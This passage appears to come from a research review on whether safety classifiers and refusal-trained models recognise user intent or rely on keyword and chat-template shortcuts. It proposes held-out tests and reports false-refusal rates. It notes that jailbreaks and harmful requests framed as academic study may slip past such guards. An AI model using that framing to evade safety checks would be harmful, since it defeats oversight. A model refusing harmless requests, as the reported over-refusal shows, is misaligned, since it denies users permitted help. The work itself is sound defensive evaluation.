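Ferrao and colleagues conclude that alarming words can override a correct description of the user's goal. For "Are you allowed to tell me instructions about illegal activities?", the fine-tuned model wrote "Ask about instructions for illegal activities" and labelled the prompt harmful. The model trained with the intent reward wrote almost the same sentence but labelled the prompt safe.

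The annotations also limit how precisely anyone can test for intent. The kappa of 0.55 measures agreement on whether a prompt was harmful, not on what the user wanted. If annotators call half of the prompts harmful, that kappa corresponds to agreement on about 78 per cent of them. In a smaller check of the intents themselves, two people judged whether 100 machine-written intents misrepresented the human ones, and they agreed on 80 (a kappa of 0.60). On prompts like these, a mismatch between a classifier and one annotator is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. A test of intent needs clearer cases or several annotators for each text.

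### Moving to another shortcut

After any of these kinds of training, a tester might repeat the masking test and find that hiding "kill" now matters less. That result is compatible with a classifier that has merely changed shortcuts. Suppose a classifier's log-odds start at −3, and it adds 5 for "kill" and 1 for "without getting caught". Training reverses the last two numbers:

| | Before training | After training |
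|---|---|---|
| Question B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Question B with "kill" masked | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| "How do I kill a running process without rebooting?" | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| "How do I plan my neighbour's surprise party without getting caught?" | 0.12 | 0.88 |

After masking during training, the removal drop for "kill" falls from 0.83 to 0.07, and the classifier allows the programmer's question. But it still only adds up phrases and now blocks the surprise party example, so these results don't show that it is closer to recognising intent.

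Liu and colleagues found something similar when they measured how much a model's resistance to harmful requests fell without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. After ordinary reinforcement learning, removing the template lowered resistance by 6.5 points. Adding the harmless counterparts cut false refusals from 74.3 to 28.7 per cent but increased this loss of resistance to 12.9 points. The model relied less on sensitive words and more on the template. Liu and colleagues had to add a second kind of training, which blocks attention to the template and rewards the same safe response. This reduced the loss to 3.6 points.

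They take the finished model's success against three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) as confirmation that it has no secondary shortcuts. That conclusion is too strong, because all of those prompts were harmful and a model can resist them by refusing more often. The harmless counterparts may also have introduced a new shortcut. They asked GPT-4o to make requests harmless by turning them towards purposes such as academic study or security audits, so a model could learn that such framing makes a request safe.

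MASKER's reconstruction task creates a different problem for the masking test. BERT can already guess some masked words from their context, and this task trains it to guess the keywords. The classifier's score may therefore fall less when "kill" is masked, even if the model relies on the word as much as before. Kennedy's penalty is designed to lower the masking score of listed group names. Both methods optimise the test's measure, directly or indirectly, so it is poor evidence of what else the training changed.

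Better evidence comes from tests that the training could not have prepared the model for:

- Rank the words again on the trained classifier and mask the new top words, using a removal method that training did not use. For a MASKER model, that means deletion or neutral words instead of mask tokens. In the example above, a new ranking by leave-one-out would put "caught" near the top.
- Leave some topic words out of the training procedure altogether. If counterparts taught the model about "kill" and "bomb", test it on harmful and harmless texts with "stab" and "poison". Improvement on the trained words alone suggests that the model has learned a list of exceptions.
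- Have different people, or a different language model, write the test pairs, and put harmful requests into the framing that training used for harmless ones. A harmful request presented as academic study should still get flagged.
- Include harmful requests without alarming words, and harmless ones in the same indirect style, since one of the guards that Karne trained on three levels of explicitness learned to flag the style itself.
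- Change the source and the format: posts from another website or a later campaign, and prompts with and without the chat template.

Each test should report both missed harm and false alarms, at a threshold fixed beforehand. Otherwise, a model that has simply become more lenient will seem to have stopped reacting to topic words.
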